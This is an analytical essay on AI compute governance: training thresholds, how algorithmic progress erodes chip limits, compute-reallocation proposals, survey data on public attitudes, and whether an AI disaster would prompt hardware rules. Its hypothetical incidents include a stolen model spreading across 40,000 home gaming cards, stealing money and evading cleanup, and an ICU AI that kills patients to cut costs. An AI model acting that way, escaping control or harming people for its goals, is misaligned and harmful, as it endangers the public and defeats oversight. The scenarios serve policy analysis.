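An H100 running at half its top speed does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or 8.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> in 100 days, so reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time would take about 12,000 of them. They would draw around 16 megawatts, a third of the threshold for New York's moratorium. Running them would require a data centre, though a fairly modest one.

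It also makes Plan A's missing 1.5% look larger. McGuire's sources put American purchases of H100s and H200s at about 4 million. If 1.5% of those went missing, the 60,000 missing chips would be enough to train five such models at once. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's figures really bad news for agreements that depend on checking computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that whether they are depends on how much computing power the more dangerous abilities need. Kaplan's statement covered most of the year's models, so the strongest could have used more.

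The figures are less of a problem for the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. To stay under that limit, a model would have to be trained with less than a hundredth of Kaplan's figure.

Any fixed limit will become outdated, however. In the 1990s, officials kept raising the limit on computer exports because ordinary machines had caught up with it. A limit meant to stop dangerous AI would have to come down instead, because algorithms get more out of the same chips each year. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 12,000 H100s today would take about 440 in three years and 16 in six, the number at which Scher and colleagues would start registering chips. Plan A's 5–10% of the world's phones and computers would fall to 0.2–0.4% in three years. Gaming cards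 would also be getting faster, so they would eventually reach the falling limit. Laws that cover models based on their training cost, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, have the same weakness.

The two-thirds figure is invented, and real progress may help small owners less than that. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help mainly in large training runs. In his hypothetical example, one method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient, but it makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If most advances are like that, companies with big data centres will gain much more from them than a hobbyist with a gaming card. Small owners might gain in another way, because *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that developers may be able to train large models on chips in several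 places, which would make the work harder to spot.

Finding better algorithms also takes chips, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

so halving the computing power available for research, with the same staff, would slow progress by about 27%. This equation is only one way to model the relationship, but Tadepalli writes that the post's main conclusion, which favours rules restricting research compute, doesn't depend on it. Limits on hardware could therefore delay the advances that will eventually make those limits useless.

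Larsen and Dean (2026), two members of the AI Futures Project, propose controlling how AI companies use their chips without restricting who owns them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they want companies to log what their chips are doing, publish the totals and let independent auditors check them. The companies would then move computing power from making models more capable towards serving customers and safety research. In their example, the share spent on capability research falls from 64% to 19%, which by Tadepalli's formula would slow software progress by about 42%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use it to prepare something stricter, such as Plan A. This first step would apply only to AI companies, and nobody would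 have to register AI chips or ordinary computers.

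## What would a worse AI incident do to attitudes toward hardware?

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, frightening incidents persuade American officials to control AI chips. Forecasters disagree about whether a real disaster would do the same. Many call such an event a warning shot, meaning an AI incident that alarms people while they can still respond. The break-ins of 2026 led to no reported injuries, and almost nobody blamed the hardware for them. People could blame the hardware after an incident that killed someone, though most forecasts are about AI in general and contain little about chips.

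### Forecasts of a backlash

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts a near shutdown of AI research if the media could blame a big technology company for millions of deaths. It cites the costly reactor rules that followed Three Mile Island. It also predicts a response like the one to the attacks of 11 September 2001, with new agencies, bigger intelligence budgets and some terrible decisions.

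The nuclear example is weaker than the post suggests, because utilities were already cancelling reactors before the accident. The forecast is also not about hardware. One commenter asked how a government could ban clusters of graphics chips without stopping a lot of computing unrelated to AI. The author had in mind hurdles like those for new medicines, and agreed that this meant banning certain kinds of organisation rather than the chips.

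AI companies seem to take a backlash seriously. Tangermann, in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, relays a report in The Economist that the industry's leaders fear a catastrophe that would turn the public against AI. Curi (2026) reported in October, in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, that companies were preparing for one. Knowing their own products well doesn't make executives good at predicting what voters will do.

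Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, compares the danger to the *Hindenburg*, a German airship that burned in 1937. Tangermann quotes him as saying that the disaster made the airship "a dead technology from that point on". The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026) reports that he called a similar moment for AI "very plausible", because companies are under heavy commercial pressure to release products before testing them properly.

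### What happened to airships

The *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937, killing 36 people. Cinema audiences around the world watched newsreel footage of the airship burning. No giant airship carried paying passengers after that month.

But airships were in trouble long before the fire. Britain gave up on them after the R101 crashed in France in 1930 and killed 48 people. Another 73 died when the US Navy's *Akron* crashed at sea in 1933. By 1937 Germany was the only country still running a passenger service, and aeroplanes were about to replace it. Pan American began flying passengers across the Atlantic in 1939. The crossing took about a day, compared with two or three by airship.

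The fire did not lead to a ban either. The *Hindenburg* was filled with flammable hydrogen because the United States had nearly all the world's helium and restricted its export. Congress responded a few months after the disaster by loosening the restriction so that foreign buyers could get helium for civilian airships. But Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, blocked a sale to Germany in 1938 because he feared the gas would have military uses. The US Navy kept flying smaller helium airships until 1962.

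The *Hindenburg* disaster shows that a spectacular accident can end the use of a technology that few people rely on and that already has a better replacement. AI is much less vulnerable to this, and computers are less vulnerable still. But a single AI product or company could easily fail after one accident, as Cruise did after a badly handled crash.

### What happened after COVID-19

The LessWrong post was a reply to the writer David Chapman, who had argued the opposite, that governments would ignore an AI disaster. He expected this because, in his view, governments decided to ignore pandemics after COVID-19 killed millions of people.

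Governments responded to the pandemic while it was happening by closing schools and borders and paying for vaccines that arrived within a year. Chapman is closer to the truth about preventing the next one. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for about $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress did not approve the plan. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, when the United States was already leaving the organisation. By September 2021, Kaiser Health News had counted at least 26 US states that had passed laws weakening the powers of public health officials.

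According to the post, COVID-19 is a bad comparison because it was a natural disaster, while an AI disaster would have a company to blame. It argues that American laboratories that make viruses more dangerous for research escaped new rules because the pandemic did not come from them. Later events partly support this. By spring 2025 the White House had endorsed the theory that the virus leaked from a laboratory in China. That May, President Trump ended federal funding for such research in China and paused it in the United States. Officials acted on an explanation that blamed a laboratory, although the evidence about the origin was still disputed.

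Commenters suggested other reasons why reactors drew stricter rules than pandemics did. A country can protect itself from reactor accidents largely by closing its own reactors, but stopping a pandemic takes many countries. Reactor rules also slow economic growth in ways the public doesn't notice, while people can see the tax money spent on preparing for a pandemic. AI chips fall in between. Most of the cost of controlling them would be hidden in prices and lost growth, which makes a law easier to pass, but one country's law would not protect it from an AI model running in another.

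### Whether people would recognise a warning

Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) argues that a disaster changes minds only if people already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next.

Elmore imagines an AI system that controls machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients to reduce costs and suffering. Hospitals report the deaths one at a time. The first hospital blames a power cut, and another blames a faulty equipment update. A family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest or settled on another explanation.

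Most of the early explanations in this story involve ordinary hardware problems. People who hear about a power cut or a broken machine want better maintenance and have no reason to think about AI chips. Confusion about the cause could therefore draw attention to equipment without making anyone afraid of computers in general.

A comment beneath the essay quotes the writer Gwern, who thinks the idea of a warning shot is circular. An incident in which nothing terrible happens can look like a narrow escape or like proof that the danger is exaggerated, so people call it a warning only if it has already convinced them of the danger. The fault can also seem trivial once a company patches it. After Three Mile Island, opinion split roughly between those who saw a narrow escape and those who saw proof that the danger was exaggerated.

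Elmore relies on an invented story and on her own reaction to ChatGPT, which led her to change careers. She has an obvious reason to believe that educating the public comes first. The July 2026 break-in caused less confusion than we would expect from her account, because OpenAI identified its own models within days of the victim's announcement. If a company stayed quiet or did not know what its model had done, the result could be much closer to the confusion she describes.

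*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, leaves this question open. It lists possible warning shots, such as an AI system slowly gathering resources or trying and failing to do harm, and calls for historical studies of what makes such events lead to useful change.

### What moves support for AI rules

Researchers can study how people react to danger by having them read about it instead of live through it. In May 2024, one team randomly assigned about 3,000 American adults to read an invented news article of roughly 400 words about the benefits of AI, a similar article about its risks, or only a short definition. Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

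| Change compared with the definition alone | After the article on benefits | After the article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect of AI on jobs, health and daily life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear effect | +0.21 |

The article on risks turned people against AI about three times as strongly as it turned them towards regulation. People can conclude that AI is dangerous without concluding that the government should deal with it, and others may have wanted rules before they read anything. The experiment was also flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but set no minimum time for the comparison group, who read only the definition. That left 1,330 people in the comparison group and 829 and 877 in the two article groups, so the remaining article readers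 may have been unusually patient or interested.

People say some AI dangers would move them to act more than others. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four messages would be most likely and which least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, those about human extinction did worst overall, and those about weapons of mass destruction came in between.

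This method ranks messages against each other and doesn't show that any of them changed anyone's mind. The study was also meant to find messages that would mobilise the public. Its search data may be more useful, because it follows a real event. Worldwide searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several well-publicised warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 with news about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The death of one named child seems to have drawn more interest in rules than many statements by experts did, although people who search for a phrase don't necessarily support a law.

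*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey that asked 1,099 Americans whether they supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI that is smarter than humans. The average answer was 4.64 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. Support for banning smarter-than-human AI itself was almost the same, at 4.66. People apparently thought of the data centres and the AI as one thing, which is not surprising, since the question described the data centres by the AI they could train.

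People who saw more risk in AI supported bans more strongly. Those who rated the risk one standard deviation higher, about 1.6 points on the seven-point scale, showed roughly one more point of support for the survey's three bans taken together. Trust in government was also associated with more support, but only about a fifth as strongly. If people react to a disaster as these figures suggest, greater fear would outweigh some loss of trust in government. But the survey compared people at one moment, so it can't show how someone's support changes when they become more afraid.

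Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger survey on what kind of rules people want. In December 2025, they questioned 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose the one they preferred from each. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

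Putting safety first made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to win than putting innovation first, about four times the effect of either of the other choices. The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. In China, that preference was too small to rule out chance. None of the proposals mentioned chips, so people who prefer safety may want chips licensed or may never have thought about them.

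Two surveys asked the same questions before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, found that the share of local elected officials who wanted AI regulated rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Each round had just over 500 officials. The only policy on the survey's list about chips and AI hardware was a subsidy for making more of them in America. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), which compares two Swiss surveys from 2022 and 2023, reports that people became less accepting of AI and more in favor of human control.

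ChatGPT's release was a product launch, so neither survey shows how people respond to mass death. No study here measures how people react to a real AI disaster, and none separates fear of hardware from fear of the AI running on it.

### Three invented incidents

The rest of this section is reasoning from the earlier cases, not evidence. The three incidents below are made up, and small differences in their details could change who gets blamed.

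#### An attack on hospitals from a rented cloud

A criminal gang sets up a front company and rents a few hundred AI chips from a large commercial cloud provider. It uses them to run AI agents that break into the networks of 140 hospitals over one weekend and lock their records. Some hospitals take nine days to recover, and about 60 patients die because treatment comes too late.

The public would blame the gang first. If the gang turned out to be in a country that would not hand it over, attention would move to the cloud company, which took the gang's money and would be easier to reach. An obvious new rule would make cloud companies check who their customers are before renting them large numbers of chips. This would make renting chips more like opening a bank account, but it would not change the rules for owning them. Legislators would have a draft to start from, because the US Commerce Department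 proposed such checks for foreign customers in January 2024.

An earlier attack suggests that even this might not happen. In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea, whose hackers were out of reach, yet the British government responded mainly by paying for better security and newer software, and nobody treated computers as the danger. Unlike WannaCry, the invented attack involves deaths and a rented data centre, and people living near that data centre would for the first time have a reason to connect their neighbourhood with an attack.

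#### An outbreak planned with AI help

Three people release a modified virus that kills 4,000 others. Four months later, police find a laptop with long conversations in which an AI model helped the group plan the release.

This incident would cause the most dread of the three but would be the worst argument for controlling chips, because answering the group's questions would have taken too little computing power for an inspector counting chips to notice. People would probably blame the company that made the model. The company would reply that the same information is in textbooks, and experts would argue for years about whether the group could have managed without help.

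Legislators might act before the answer is known. After the anthrax letters, Congress tightened the rules on laboratories within nine months, while the FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect. The first new rules after this outbreak could also cover laboratories, since officials already have a system for regulating them. Many firms that make DNA to order already check their customers voluntarily, and a law could require all of them to do so. Rules on AI models, such as compulsory tests before release or limits on publishing a model's weights, would probably follow once the conversations became public. If any hardware became suspect, it would more likely be machines that make DNA than machines that run AI.

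#### A model loose on home graphics cards

Someone steals the weights of a capable AI model and releases it with a program that takes over home computers. Nobody can find the thief. The model spreads to 40,000 gaming cards, steals money from online accounts and moves to new machines when owners clean the old ones.

Suppose the weights take up 500 gigabytes and each card has 24 gigabytes of memory. One copy of the model then needs at least 21 cards, so 40,000 cards could run about 1,900 copies. The copies would be slow, because the cards would have to exchange data over home internet connections. But officials could switch off thousands of cards and still leave hundreds of copies running.

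The developer would get some of the blame for letting the weights escape, but neither punishing it nor ordering it to shut down the original would stop the copies. Officials could still act only on the cards, and governments have often turned to controlling objects in that situation. Unlike the radio amateurs of 1917, the owners would number many millions, and most would see themselves as victims.

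The closest real case is Mirai, a program that took over hundreds of thousands of internet-connected cameras and other devices in 2016 and used them to knock major websites offline. Although police caught the three young Americans who wrote it, worries about insecure devices still led California to require "reasonable" security features in them from 2020, and Britain banned easily guessed default passwords from 2024. Those rules applied to manufacturers and did not require owners to register their devices. Gaming cards could face similar security standards, and governments might also gain the power to make internet companies disconnect infected homes. Registration of the most powerful cards seems less likely, unless the model went on to kill people.

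This is also the incident most likely to change how people feel about their own computers. In the surveys described earlier, people considered household machines safe partly because they felt in control of them. Someone whose computer had been running a criminal AI model for weeks without their knowledge might no longer feel in control of it.

| Driver | Hospitals | Outbreak | Home cards |
|---|---|---|---|
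| Dread | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Unfamiliar | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Visible victims | Yes | Yes | Few |
| Agreed cause | Mostly | Not at first | Mostly |
| Draft ready | Yes | Yes | No |
| Easy target | Cloud company | AI company and laboratories | No, the cards are scattered |
| Weak opponents | No | Partly | No |
| *Probably blamed* | *Gang, then cloud company* | *Planners, then AI company* | *Thief and developer, then the cards* |
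| *Rule that might follow* | *Checks on cloud customers* | *Tests of models, checks on DNA orders* | *Security standards for cards* |

AI data centres, the hardware most chip-control plans target, receive little direct blame in any of the three incidents. They would face the most suspicion after an incident clearly caused by the amount of computing power itself, for example if a company trained a much larger model than any before and immediately lost control of it. Even then, people might instead blame the company for building the model.

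### How a reaction could misfire

A rule made after an incident could easily restrict the wrong hardware. A commenter on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* worried that the public might end up unable to buy graphics cards while AI laboratories carried on as before. That seems plausible in the home-card incident, where the harm would visibly come from gaming machines. Yet a ban on selling new cards would not affect the 40,000 already infected or the data centre where the stolen model was trained. Another commenter thought Congress might accidentally outlaw some of the work needed to make AI safe. University researchers who study dangerous behaviour in AI models could be affected, because they often need both the models and a fair number of chips.

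A disaster could also divide the parties. They were growing closer on AI regulation before 2026, at least among the officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed. Between 2022 and 2023, support for regulation rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, which halved the gap from 32 points to 16. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made no clear difference to the kind of rules people preferred. But a disaster could make AI regulation partisan, as the pandemic did with masks, which were not a party issue in 2019. Once leaders disagree about whether to blame a company, a foreign enemy or the president, their voters may follow. Rules on chips might survive this better than rules on models, because both parties can present them as a way to contain China, though the rules would then be about China rather than the dangers of AI.

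Fear can speed up a technological race as well as stop one. The Soviet Union alarmed Americans when it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Within about a year, the United States had created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and it soon roughly tripled the budget of its National Science Foundation.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that an AI disaster might have the same effect. In a simplified version, a country that wins the race to build advanced AI gets W and the loser gets S. A catastrophe would cost both of them D. Its probability is p if the country gets there first and q if the rival does. The advantage of winning is then

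(W − pD) − (S − qD) = (W − S) + (q − p)D

If both countries' AI is equally risky (p = q), the harm from a disaster, D, doesn't affect the advantage of winning. An incident that makes everyone expect a larger D then gives neither country a reason to slow down. If a country thinks its own AI is safer, a larger D makes winning more urgent. Suppose that, before counting any disaster, winning is worth W = 100 and losing is worth S = 0. Suppose also that D = 500 and that the chance of disaster is p = 10% if the country wins and q = 20% if its rival does. The advantage of winning is then 150, and it rises to 200 if an incident doubles D to 1,000.

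The paper concludes that a disaster would slow the race only if it changed the rewards, for instance by making developers pay for harm or share what they win. This result assumes that each country is a single player who cares about winning and losing. It leaves out voters, protests and elections, as well as agreements such as Plan A, which are meant to let rivals stop together. Still, governments that had just seen an AI system break into hospitals might want such a system of their own. They could then restrict chips for everyone else and buy more for the military, much as the United States closed amateur radio stations in 1917 and kept the navy's on the air.

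Emergency powers can last long after the emergency. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and his successors were still renewing it in 2025. An expiry date helps only if legislators don't keep extending it. Congress set one for some of the surveillance powers it created in October 2001, then extended two of them repeatedly before they lapsed in 2020. A remote off switch built into AI chips would be harder to give up than a legal power, because it would still be in the chips after the law requiring it had expired.
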